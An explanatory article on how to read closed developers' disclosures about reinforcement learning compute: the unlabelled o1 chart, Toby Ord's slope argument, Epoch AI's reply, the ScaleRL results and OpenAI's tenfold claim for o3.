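# Interpreting closed developers' statements about reinforcement learning compute scale

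## Training stages, compute units and what closed developers publish

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train the model by running an enormous number of calculations that gradually adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. The total number of these calculations is the model's training compute. Since 2024, developers have used a growing share of training compute for reinforcement learning (RL), the method behind reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering.

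It is hard to find out how large that part has become. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and xAI, which makes Grok, are closed developers, meaning they sell access to their models but keep most training details private. Both have said something about the scale of their RL, mostly through multipliers such as "ten times more" and charts without numbers. Understanding these statements takes some knowledge of how training works and the units people use to measure compute.

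### Pretraining and RL training

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of data. The text already exists, so the chips can process many tokens in parallel. At each position, the model predicts the next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the token that follows and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right token more probable next time. Developers track this stage by the pretraining loss, which *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes as a measure of how well the raw model compresses text.

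Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, points out that this loss does not depend on the RL stage. A model can therefore improve considerably while its loss stays the same. For example, Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites Anthropic data showing that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index.

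RL training comes later and uses text that the model writes. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a loop. The developer picks a batch of tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers. The current model writes several complete attempts at each task, and a checking program or another model scores them. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely, and the updated model starts on the next batch. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) says that the reasoning model o1 learned through RL to correct its mistakes and to try a different approach when the current one failed.

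Even a small model generates a lot of text in this loop. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning went through 90 rounds, with 64 problems per round and 8 attempts at each problem, for a total of about 46,000 attempts. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the training compute of AI models, assumes 10,000 tokens per attempt and so estimates that the model generated about 460 million tokens.

Generating this text is slow, and developers must repeat it throughout training because each update changes the model and makes earlier attempts outdated, though some systems can use attempts from slightly older versions. The model must also generate each attempt one token at a time, because every token depends on the ones before it. *SortedRL (2026)* attributes the bottleneck to memory, because the chips must keep reloading the model's parameters and the stored context, and the speed of that transfer limits them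 more than the arithmetic does. One round of generation for a leading reasoning model with 32 billion parameters typically takes 15 to 20 minutes.

Some of the chip time used in reinforcement learning teaches the model nothing. In one common method, the training program compares each attempt's score with the scores of other attempts at the same task. If all the scores are the same, the model learns nothing from the comparison, even though the attempts took as much compute to generate as any others. If the program waits for a whole batch to finish, a few very long attempts also leave most of the chips idle.

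Gholipour and colleagues collected earlier measurements in which generation took roughly 70 percent, 85 percent and, for long outputs, over 90 percent of the time in an RL step. In their own tests, it took 49 percent on ordinary requests and 58 percent on requests with long chains of reasoning. They attribute the difference from the earlier measurements to the shorter answers in their ordinary requests. So "most of the time goes to generation" is a fair summary for models that reason at length, though none of these figures comes from inside OpenAI or xAI. The figures are also shares of time, which is only one way to count compute.

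### FLOP, GPU-hours and utilization

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on a chip, such as a single multiplication. Analysts write large totals as, for example, 1e24, which means a 1 followed by 24 zeros. Epoch AI gives a total of about 4e25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024. FLOP per second is a measure of a chip's speed, not of the amount of work done.

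Most developers train on chips called graphics processing units (GPUs). A GPU-hour is one of these chips occupied for one hour, however much arithmetic it does in that time. The unit suits anyone who rents chips, since they pay by the hour.

Utilization connects the two units. Every chip has a peak arithmetic rate, and no real run sustains it, because chips wait for data, for memory and for one another. Utilization is the share of the peak that a run achieves. The conversion is then a multiplication:

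FLOP = chips × hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × peak FLOP per second × utilization

A hypothetical run on 1,000 chips for 100 hours uses 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.6e8 chip-seconds. If each chip has a peak rate of 1e15 FLOP per second, the run could perform at most 3.6e23 operations, and 40 percent utilization reduces that to about 1.4e23. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour that Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, the run would cost $150,000 to $300,000.

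For real runs, the hardest factor to pin down is usually the last one, utilization. Nvidia reported that the RL stage of its Llama-Nemotron Ultra model took 140,000 hours on H100 chips. Epoch AI converted this to 1.5e23 FLOP by assuming 30 percent utilization, but noted that utilization for RL might differ from that of other large runs. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 percent for RL, compared with 15 to 35 percent for pretraining. (The appendix to their article gives a still lower range for RL, 1 to 10 percent.) Nvidia's run comes to 2.5e22 FLOP at 5 percent and 1e23 at 20 percent, so two defensible estimates differ by a factor of four even though Nvidia published the chip-hours in full. The number format also matters, since an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

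### Ratios and absolute amounts

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Two orders of magnitude are a factor of 100, and half an order is a factor of about 3.

A statement such as "an order of magnitude more compute" gives only a ratio, so readers cannot calculate the amount of compute without knowing the baseline. An increase from 1e22 to 1e23 FLOP is tenfold, and so is one from 1e24 to 1e25, though the second involves a hundred times as much compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs (2025)* reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, used 100,000 GPU-hours for RL training, equal to 3.75 percent of its pretraining compute. Readers can use the GPU-hours to estimate the run's cost or compare it with another company's run, but they cannot do either with the percentage alone.

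Closed developers still tend to publish only compute ratios, as they did with the early reasoning models. In 2026 Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, announced that it was training a much larger model with SpaceXAI, using "10x more total compute", but gave no FLOP figure.

### Three disclosures and their readers

Outside analysts who want to know how far OpenAI and xAI had scaled RL keep returning to three statements:

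- 12 September 2024: OpenAI launched o1 with a chart of the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for high school students, against training compute and against the compute spent on answering, with no numbers on the compute axes.
- 16 April 2025: OpenAI (2025) launched o3, the successor to o1, with the statement that it had pushed "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning".
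- 9 July 2025: xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) announced RL training "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, and the launch video included a chart that draws RL about level with pretraining.

Some open developers report their compute more fully. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model (2026)* lists 763 GPU-hours for the released model's RL run and about 25,000 for the longest phase of its continued pretraining. It also specifies what the count excludes, such as tests, discarded runs and retries.

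Developers of the leading closed models publish little about their training compute. Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026) report in *AI leaders say they want transparency* that most published figures are indirect estimates by Epoch AI, which can be off by a factor of 30 or more. In a shorter version, *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) adds that no company has directly reported training compute for any of the leading models on their timeline. Almost every leading model of the past year lacks even a rough outside estimate.

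Anthropic now publishes data on how it divides its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In December 2026, it also stated that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 1e26 FLOP to train. Closed developers rarely give absolute bounds, and readers still had to interpret this one. The opening post of *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong, had to cite a separate clarification on social media to establish that the bound includes RL. Vladimir Nesov, who regularly analyzes AI hardware there, replied that the largest models could exceed the bound because it covers only "most" models. He also considered whether the training had used 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic.

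Forum analysts read such statements, as does Epoch AI, which uses them to estimate how much compute went into particular models and how long the growth can last. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, works from all three disclosures above and concludes that increasing RL compute is an inefficient way to improve models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord and calls the data on RL scaling "thin". The trade press reads the statements with investment in mind. In the semiconductor newsletter SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) argue that "major capability gains are coming from ramping RL compute".

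Forecasts of AI progress depend on how large the RL stage already is, because enlarging a small stage adds much less to total compute than enlarging a large one by the same factor. In Ord's illustration, RL training starts out adding 1 percent to the compute of pretraining. A tenfold increase in RL then raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute, or by about 9 percent. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A forecaster who does not know how a company's RL compute compares with its pretraining compute cannot say whether the company's recent pace can continue. Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler ask the broader question of how much recent progress came from more compute and how much from better methods. Chip factories and power plants limit the growth of compute, while better methods face no comparable physical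 limit.

Estimating cost also requires absolute amounts and a clear statement of what they cover. According to Denain and Wu's figures, the final training runs of released models accounted for only 9.6 percent of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Absolute amounts also matter because some laws attach duties to a model once its training passes a set number of FLOP, and readers cannot determine from a multiplier whether a model has passed that threshold.

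Most disagreements over the three disclosures come down to one of four questions, which are worth putting to any statement about the scale of RL:

1. What is it a ratio of? "Training compute" can mean the RL stage alone, the whole final run, or the run together with the experiments that preceded it. Even "RL stage" is less definite than it sounds, because many developers first train the model on worked examples of good reasoning, and Epoch AI notes that it is ambiguous whether this counts as reasoning training.
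2. Against which baseline? "Ten times more" needs an earlier model or run to be ten times more than, and the size of that run may itself be unknown.
3. In which unit? Two stages can occupy the same chips for the same number of hours and differ severalfold in FLOP, since utilization is usually lower in RL.
4. On whose evidence? A developer has its own records and its own reasons for choosing what to show. An outside analyst may have measured distances on a picture of a chart, or carried over a figure from another company's model, and in that case the estimate is only as good as the assumption that the two are alike.

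## The o1 chart: what an axis without numbers shows

The o1 chart of September 2024 has two panels, each with dots that rise from left to right. The left panel plots AIME accuracy against training compute, and the right one plots it against test-time compute, OpenAI's term for the compute spent on answering. Both compute axes are logarithmic. Only the vertical axes have numbers, which give pass@1 accuracy, the share of problems the model solves with one attempt at each.

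An AIME exam has 15 problems, so each is worth 6.7 percentage points. In the tables that accompany the chart, OpenAI reports pass@1 scores of 9.3 percent for GPT-4o, a model without reasoning training; 44.6 percent for o1-preview, the early version it released with the chart; and 74.4 percent for o1.

"Training compute" in the left panel could mean RL alone or the whole run including pretraining. The text above the chart equates train-time compute with "more reinforcement learning", and the range of the dots, a factor of about 100, supports that reading. If the axis included pretraining, every dot would include the full pretraining compute. The last dot could then be 100 times the first only if o1's RL had used at least 99 times as much compute as its pretraining. *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the October 2025 essay in which Ord first set out his argument, puts the RL compute of the first reasoning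 models at something like 1 percent of pretraining. So the axis counts RL alone, unless the dots come from base models of very different sizes.

### Distances, ratios and the missing starting point

On a logarithmic axis, the horizontal position p of a dot depends on its compute C like this:

p = a + b · log10(C)

Here b is the printed width of one decade (one factor of ten), and a sets where the scale begins. For two dots, a cancels:

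p2 − p1 = b · log10(C2 / C1)

A reader who knows b, the distance on the axis that represents a tenfold increase in compute, can turn any distance along the axis into a ratio. If b is 3 centimeters and the second dot lies 6 centimeters to the right of the first, the second represents 10^(6/3), or 100, times as much compute.

The value of *a* can't be measured from the printed chart. If every dot had represented a thousand times more compute, each would move three powers of ten to the right, the designer would move the frame to match, and the printed chart would look the same.

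The unit can't be read from the chart either. OpenAI's description of the image mentions only "compute", which could be FLOP or GPU-hours. If utilization stays constant during training, converting one into the other multiplies every value by the same number, which changes a but not the distances between points. If utilization drifts as the model's answers get longer, the distances change too.

Tick marks without numbers are enough to find b. The marks for 2 through 9 times a power of ten sit at 30, 48, 60, 70, 78, 85, 90 and 95 percent of the way to the next power. They get closer together toward the right, and then the pattern repeats, so one cycle is one decade.

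Without ticks, b is also unknown, so the same 6 centimeters could represent a factor of 10 or of 10,000. The reader can tell only the order of the dots and how the gaps between them compare. Equal gaps mean equal factors, and a gap twice as wide means the square of the factor.

The o1 chart belongs to the better case. Ord read almost exactly two orders of magnitude off each panel despite the missing numbers. His paper from the following month reproduces a version of the chart in which OpenAI included major tick marks and relative numbers, and these confirm the factor of 100. The relative numbers give compute as multiples of a starting amount that OpenAI did not disclose, so a remains unknown.

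### What the dots could be

OpenAI does not say whether a dot in the left panel is a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through one long run) or the end point of a separate run.

Whether the dots are checkpoints of one run or separate runs affects the total compute only modestly. If they are checkpoints, the total for the panel equals the compute at the last dot. If they are, say, five separate runs evenly spaced on a log scale over a hundredfold range, the total is about 1.5 times the compute at the last dot, because the largest run uses much more than the others.

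Whether the points are checkpoints from a single run matters more for the slope. Developers often shrink the parameter adjustments toward the end of a run, which tends to add some accuracy that a checkpoint from the middle of the run lacks. A line through such checkpoints would start too low and look too steep. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, a February 2025 OpenAI paper that reprints the two panels, reports that OpenAI made a version of o1 for a programming olympiad by resuming RL from the o1 checkpoint. OpenAI evidently saves and extends its RL runs, so checkpoints are the more natural guess, though still only a guess.

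Each panel varies one quantity and holds the other fixed. For the left panel, OpenAI had to choose how long the model could think at each stage of training, and for the right one, it had to choose a model with some amount of training. The published scores suggest that the headline result came from different settings. OpenAI ran its benchmarks at the maximal test-time setting unless it specified otherwise, and o1 scored 74.4 percent. Ord reads the left panel as ending at about 66 percent and the right one at about 80. The left panel may end lower because the model had less time to think or because training continued past the last dot. Neither possibility would explain why the right panel ends above the score for the maximal setting, though part of that gap may come from reading dots off an image.

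The settings matter because training and thinking time interact, as Hou, Lv and colleagues (2025) showed with open models in *T1*. They trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on worked examples and then applied RL. At several stages, they tested it on AIME 2024 with its reasoning cut off at different lengths, having it answer from there. Before RL, and still at 30 percent of the RL steps, the model gained little from even the longest reasoning allowed, but later it gained much more. Overall, RL raised its AIME score from 24.9 to 50.6 percent.

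The slope of a test-time panel depends on how much RL the model had beforehand, and the slope of a training panel depends on how long the model may think. If OpenAI let o1's answers lengthen freely during training, the later dots in the left panel had more thinking time as well as more RL, so the panel mixes the two effects.

It is unclear what OpenAI varied in the right panel. In *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, published the month o1 launched, Interconnects guessed that o1 wrote several candidates for each step of its reasoning and rated them itself, and that OpenAI raised test-time compute by increasing the number of candidates. But an OpenAI representative had said that o1 was a model and not a system, which fits better with one long chain of thought. The February 2025 paper also describes o1 as generating an extended chain of thought before answering. If o1 worked that way, OpenAI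 more likely varied the length of the chain.

Interconnects also matched o1-preview's AIME score to the dots on the chart and concluded that the model was a substantially scaled-down version of o1. That seems right, but the chart doesn't show what OpenAI scaled down. On Ord's readings, o1-preview's score of 44.6 percent lies 0.7 decades into the left panel, which would mean a twentieth of the RL compute of the last dot. The same score lies 0.8 decades into the right panel, which would mean a fifteenth of the test-time compute. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* suggests that RL compute was scaled down, since it attributes o1's lead over o1-preview on a software benchmark to additional RL compute.

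### Ord's slope comparison

Since the chart gives ratios and accuracies, a reader can work out how much accuracy each factor of ten bought. Ord built his argument on this:

1. Both panels use the same vertical scale, and each covers about 100x in compute.
2. In both, the dots lie close to a straight line, which Ord takes to be the central part of a larger S-curve.
3. Over its 100x, RL training lifts accuracy from about 33 to 66 percent. Test-time compute lifts it from about 20 to 80 percent.
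4. The RL line is therefore about half as steep.
5. On a logarithmic axis, half the slope means twice as many decades for the same gain. Test-time compute needs 100x to go from 20 to 80 percent, so RL needs 10,000x.

Over two decades of compute (a factor of 100), scaling RL adds 33 points, or 16.5 per decade, and scaling test-time compute adds 60 points, or 30 per decade. At 16.5 points per decade, gaining 60 points takes 3.6 decades, or a factor of about 4,300. Ord gets 10,000 because he rounds the ratio of the slopes (0.55) to one half.

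A gap between 4,300 and 10,000 would not matter much to an argument about orders of magnitude, but it shows how sensitive the result is. The slope is used in an exponent, so small errors in reading the dots become large errors in the result. Misreading each end of the left panel by three percentage points, less than half of one AIME problem, would be enough to change the answer several-fold. It would be about 1,200x if the panel really ran from 30 to 69 percent, and about 28,000x if it ran from 36 to 63 percent.

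Ord has some support from outside the chart. He finds that the score of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another AIME benchmark also climbs from 20 to 80 percent as test-time compute increases 100x, and that several OpenAI models show a similar slope on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract puzzles. He adds that for some models and benchmarks, scores level off below 80 percent or have a different, often worse, slope.

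For RL, he uses a chart from the o3 launch video, which plots accuracy on another version of AIME against what he takes to be RL compute. The chart covers three orders of magnitude of o1's training and one more of o3's, and accuracy rises from about 26 to 88 percent. That is 62 points over four orders of magnitude, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase, close to the 16.5 from the first chart. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent takes about 7,400 times as much RL compute.

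The agreement is real but less independent than it looks, because three of the four orders of magnitude again come from o1 and only the last adds a new model. The o1 curve also spans one more order of magnitude than it did in the 2024 panel. OpenAI may have left the early part out of that panel, trained o1 further afterwards, or counted compute differently.

Ord's other check compares models by the number of tokens they need. If a tenfold increase in RL helps half as much as a tenfold increase in thinking, it should be worth half of a tenfold increase in tokens on a log scale, or roughly 3x more tokens. On OpenAI's chart, o3 matches o1's accuracy with about a third of the tokens, as predicted. GPT-5 has a similar lead over o3 on two other benchmarks, which Ord says would fit a further tenfold increase in RL. This last comparison cannot test the rule, because OpenAI did not disclose the increase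 for GPT-5 and Ord infers it from the rule.

He also connects the shallow slope to how little information RL gets from each unit of compute, less than a ten-thousandth of what pretraining gets. A constant disadvantage cannot explain a shallow slope, because it multiplies the compute needed at every level of accuracy by the same factor, which moves the line to the right without changing its steepness. The disadvantage would have to grow during training, which could happen if answers get longer. Suppose the length of an attempt rises in proportion to the number of training steps so far. Total compute then rises with the square of the number of steps, so 100x more compute allows only 10x more steps. If accuracy follows the logarithm of the number of steps, that alone halves the slope.

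### Epoch AI's reply

In February 2026, Epoch AI answered Ord in its newsletter. It agrees with much of his case, including that more test-time compute is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already solve with enough thinking, and that RL helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs. But it adds that RL also makes some tasks possible that no amount of test-time compute could have solved before. So "10,000x of RL equals 100x of thinking" can hold only over the range where both work, as on the o1 chart, and a developer could not skip the RL and get the same result with longer answers. For example, the early checkpoints of Hou and colleagues barely improved with more room to think.

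Epoch AI questions the slope because the axis has no numbers, the chart has few dots, and scaling trends often depend on details outsiders cannot see. It advises treating the 10,000x figure "with a grain of salt".

The missing numbers are the least serious of these problems, because comparing the slopes requires only ratios, and the version of the chart with relative numbers provides them. The small number of points and the hidden settings are harder to work around, for the reasons above.

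Epoch AI gives more weight to another argument, that the slope depends partly on the algorithm. It cites an experiment in which a newer RL recipe, ScaleRL, had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1. A difference that large would be enough to overturn Ord's result. Doubling 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute gives 33, slightly more than the 30 he reads for test-time compute, and going from 20 to 80 percent would then take about 66 times the compute instead of thousands of times.

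Epoch AI thinks something like this likely happened at OpenAI, because RL was such a small part of the training cost of o1 and o3 that OpenAI had little reason to make it efficient. It also expects better tasks and training environments to have helped since. Ord's reading of the o3 chart suggests otherwise for the one step it covers, since the results over o3's extra tenfold increase in RL compute continue at roughly the old slope. One tenfold increase at one company is not much evidence about later models, though, so Ord's figure is a fair description of o1 and o3 but a poor constant to use in a forecast, including his own forecast that cheap RL scaling will soon end.

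### ScaleRL and the invisible ceiling

The experiment Epoch AI cites comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, by researchers at Meta and several universities. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They set aside 1,000 problems, and every 100 training steps they had the model attempt each one 16 times. Unlike OpenAI, they labeled the compute axis in GPU-hours and explained that the dots were checkpoints of a single run.

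To these points they fitted an S-curve:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after compute C, and R0 is the share at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches as compute grows. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises.

The researchers first varied one design choice at a time in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. Some chips generate attempts continuously while others update the model, and the model's last layer uses more precise arithmetic. The recipe also drops tasks on which all attempts get the same score and retires tasks once the model solves them at least 90 percent of the time.

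Some of these choices mainly change how fast the model improves, and others change the ceiling. In an early test, the more precise arithmetic raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The steepness of a line on a chart depends on both. At its midpoint, the S-curve gains about 0.58 × B × (A − R0) per tenfold increase in compute, so a higher ceiling makes the curve steeper even if B stays the same.

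Epoch AI's comparison is between ScaleRL and GRPO, which differ in many respects at once, and the GRPO run became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many attempts ran into the length limit. Changing a single part of the finished recipe makes a smaller difference. When the researchers put back an older formula for updating the model, B fell from 2.01 to 1.77 and the ceiling hardly moved. OpenAI described o1's improvement as smooth, so OpenAI was probably not starting from a recipe that was breaking down, and it may have had less than a doubling to gain. But its RL runs were much larger, and there is no good way to apply the comparison to them.

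In the paper's best-known result, the researchers fitted an S-curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, extended it to 100,000, and found that the rest of the run followed it closely. The curve's fitted ceiling was 0.645. A power law, the usual shape for pretraining, had a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted to the same data, meaning that the model would eventually solve everything. Both fits left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours. When the researchers left out the first 5,000 instead, the power law's ceiling fell to 0.74, while the S-curve's did not change.

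Fitting an S-curve could locate the ceiling because the run had already come close to it, so the data included the bend. With the published values for this run (B = 1.70 and Cmid = 10,909 GPU-hours), the model had made 93 percent of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours.

The o1 panel has no visible bend, so it could show the straight stretch of an S-curve with any of many ceilings. The table below compares different curves through Ord's two end points for the left panel, 33 and 66 percent. The S-curves start from zero accuracy at very low compute.

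| Assumed ceiling | Accuracy in the middle of the panel | RL compute needed to go from 20 to 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| None (straight line) | 49.5% | about 4,300x |
| 100% | 49.4% | about 11,000x |
| 90% | 50.2% | about 19,000x |
| 80% | 51.6% | no amount is enough |

Within the panel, the curves are farthest apart in the middle, where they differ by about two points, or a third of one AIME problem. That gap is too small to detect from a few dots on an image, but the curves diverge widely beyond the panel. Ord's 10,000x is close to the figure for a ceiling of 100 percent, so his rounding introduces little error if o1 could in principle have learned to solve every problem. The later o3 score of about 88 percent makes a low ceiling less likely for OpenAI's models in general, but o3 may have started from a different base model, and its score comes from a different version of the test.

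Later work confirms that the shape is hard to identify. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both an S-curve and a straight line in log compute to RL runs, and both matched the data almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99 (1 would be a perfect fit). The leveling-off usually appears only at amounts of compute that most such runs never reach. On mathematics, forecasts were highly reliable up to about twice the compute used for fitting, but they were less reliable on coding and planning. Ord has to extend the o1 chart's line by another factor of 100 in all to get from 100x to 10,000x, partly below the first dot and partly above the last.

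The ScaleRL curves also hold only for a given model and set of training problems. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025) notes that the study doesn't show how different data would change the results or how to choose the base model. It describes such curves mainly as a tool for deciding which algorithm to use for a long run. The base model makes a large difference, since a bigger model in the same study overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute.

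### How the slope depends on pretraining

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence directly. Varying pretraining and RL together is too expensive with large language models, so they used chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, trained them on examples of reasoning written out as sequences of moves, and then applied RL on chess puzzles. The reward was 1 if the model found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise. They ran 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

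Most of their runs were too short to show a ceiling, so they used a straight line in log compute, the same shape Ord sees in the o1 panels:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log10 C_RL − log10 C_ref)

R is accuracy on the puzzles, and C_RL is the compute spent on RL. C_ref is a fixed reference amount, 1e20 FLOP. The first term, f(L), is the accuracy at C_ref and depends on the pretraining loss L. The second term contains the slope g, the gain in accuracy for each tenfold increase in RL compute. The slope depends on the number of parameters N and the number of pretraining tokens T.

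Both terms were predictable. Models with a lower pretraining loss did better after RL, and at the highest amounts of RL compute, ranking models by pretraining loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by performance after RL (a rank correlation of 0.99). The slope rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens (a correlation of 0.84), so a model that had seen more games gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Model size had a weaker effect on the slope.

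If large language models behave the same way, the slope of 16.5 points per decade reflects o1's base model as much as RL. A successor with more pretraining would then have a steeper line even if OpenAI didn't change its RL algorithm. For their chess models, Shen and colleagues used the fitted law to calculate that RL's best share of total compute rises with the budget, from about 20 percent for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28 percent for one with 680 million.

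They also found that the benefit of RL depended on the measure. RL steadily improved pass@1, the measure on the o1 chart. When a model had 16 attempts at each puzzle and needed only one success, RL added little for the larger models and sometimes made them slightly worse. By this measure, more pretraining was often the better use of compute. A chart of o1's training with such a measure on its vertical axis might have looked much flatter.

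These results come from chess, which limits how far they generalize. The models used a vocabulary of 81 tokens and reasoned in moves, not in language, and a program could check every move exactly. Even the largest compute budget in the calculations, 1e21 FLOP, is about 10,000 times smaller than the roughly 1e25 FLOP that Ord gives for pretraining leading models. The straight line also did not hold on easy puzzles, where strong models were already close to the maximum and their slopes shrank. The same could happen to a model that solves three quarters of AIME problems.

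The researchers repeated part of the study with text. They pretrained a language model with 1 billion parameters mainly on mathematical material, then used RL on mathematics problems to train 14 versions of it that had between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pretraining. Versions with more pretraining again improved faster and reached higher final performance. Because all 14 had the same number of parameters, the experiment confirms the effect of pretraining data, but the effect of model size remains untested outside chess. Applying the law to o1 would require knowing the size of its base model and the number of tokens used to pretrain it, and OpenAI published neither with the chart.

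## The o3 claim: ten times more of which compute

OpenAI did put a number on the increase for o3. On its launch page of 16 April 2025, under the heading "Continuing to scale reinforcement learning", OpenAI reports retracing the scaling path of its GPT models, "this time in RL", and increasing both training compute and thinking time by a further order of magnitude. The launch video included the chart of AIME accuracy that Ord used to check o1's slope. Epoch AI places the chart 18 minutes and 45 seconds into the video and notes that the presenters explained nothing beyond what it shows. Buntz (2025), in *OpenAI releases o3, a model that tops 99% of human competitors*, quotes the presenters at length on tools, images, coding and release dates, but not on training compute.

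The text and the chart each supply some information the other lacks. The sentence that gives the multiplier mentions RL but no baseline, and o1 comes up only in the next sentence, which is about speed and cost. The chart puts o1 and o3 on the same axis, so the baseline must be the end of o1's curve. People use "an order of magnitude" loosely for anything from about 3 to 30, but Epoch AI and Ord both read a factor of ten off the chart. Neither the text nor the chart makes clear which compute OpenAI counted.

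### Two launches, two models called o3

OpenAI presented o3 at two easily confused events, a preview on 20 December 2024 and the release in April 2025. In a live blog of the preview stream, the software developer Simon Willison recorded a bar chart with o3 at 96.7 percent on AIME 2024. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Announcement* (2025), lists the release as starting at 17:00 UTC on 16 April 2025. Ord takes the compute chart from the launch video, so the chart dates from April.

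The o3 that OpenAI previewed in December is also a different model from the o3 it released in April. OpenAI confirmed this to ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, which had tested the preview. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the preview handled only text, while the released model also takes images. OpenAI included 75 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in the preview's training but did not train the released model on it directly. It also tuned the released model for chat and other products, and offered users less test-time compute than the preview had.

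The preview accordingly scored higher than the released model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the preview solved 75.7 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 test within the $10,000 limit for the public leaderboard, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much compute. The released model solved 41 percent at its low setting and 53 percent at medium.

The tenfold claim therefore applies to the April model. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much RL the December model had, or whether OpenAI built the April model from it. Pairing the 96.7 percent score with the tenfold increase combines two models, and probably two measures as well, because o1 scored 83.3 percent in the December chart, well above its September pass@1 score of 74.4 percent.

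In the same sentence, OpenAI also claims an extra order of magnitude in thinking time. The passage compares o3 with o1 in ChatGPT at equal latency and cost, and adds that o3 keeps improving when allowed to think longer. So the tenfold increase probably describes how long OpenAI let o3 think in its own tests, since a typical ChatGPT user wasn't getting ten times as much thinking as with o1.

### Three possible scopes

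The claim's meaning depends heavily on whether "training compute" refers to RL alone, the whole final run, or all development including experiments. Ord's illustration, which sets pretraining at 1 and RL at 0.01, can stand in for o1.

If the claim covers RL alone, o3's RL comes to 0.1, and the whole run grows by only about 9 percent.

If the tenfold figure covers the whole run, total compute has to grow from 1.01 to 10.1, with the original pretraining compute set to 1. OpenAI would have needed either to keep the same base model and raise RL compute from 0.01 to 9.1, a 910-fold increase that would use about nine times as much compute on RL as on pretraining, or to train a new base model with roughly ten times the pretraining compute. Either would have been a far bigger undertaking than a tenfold increase in a small RL stage.

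The widest scope also includes experiments. Epoch AI notes that developing a reasoning model may cost far more than the main training run, because a company may have to run many experiments in parallel to learn which problems and reward models work. In a later article on GPT-5, Epoch AI says that needing so much testing was a main reason OpenAI could not simply scale post-training (the stages after pretraining) on a larger model.

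If the multiplier includes experiments, it only loosely constrains how much the final run grew. Suppose o1 used 1 unit of compute for its final RL run and 4 for experiments. Ten times that total is 50 units. OpenAI could have used 5 of them for o3's final run and 45 for experiments, or 25 for each, so the final run could have grown fivefold or 25-fold.

The chart makes this widest reading, which includes compute used for experiments, unlikely. It pairs a model's accuracy with the compute used to train that model, and an abandoned experiment adds nothing to the accuracy of the model OpenAI went on to train. The written claim is looser, since the passage opens with what OpenAI observed "throughout the development" of o3. But it probably restates the chart, in which case it excludes experiments too.

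### Why the axis cannot be total compute

The remaining possibilities are that the claim refers to RL compute alone or to compute for the whole training run. The o1 and o3 curves together span four orders of magnitude. Total compute could vary that much only if RL came to use far more compute than pretraining, or if the early points included almost no pretraining.

The first is implausible for the same reason as on the o1 chart. If every point includes a complete pretraining run, a hundredfold rise in RL compute, from 0.001 to 0.1 of pretraining compute, multiplies the total by only 1.1. The table shows where such points would sit on an axis printed at 3 centimeters per factor of ten.

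| RL compute (pretraining = 1) | Total compute | Distance from the first point, RL axis | Distance from the first point, total-compute axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.001 | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 3 cm | 0.01 cm |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 6 cm | 0.12 cm |
| 1 | 2 | 9 cm | 0.90 cm |

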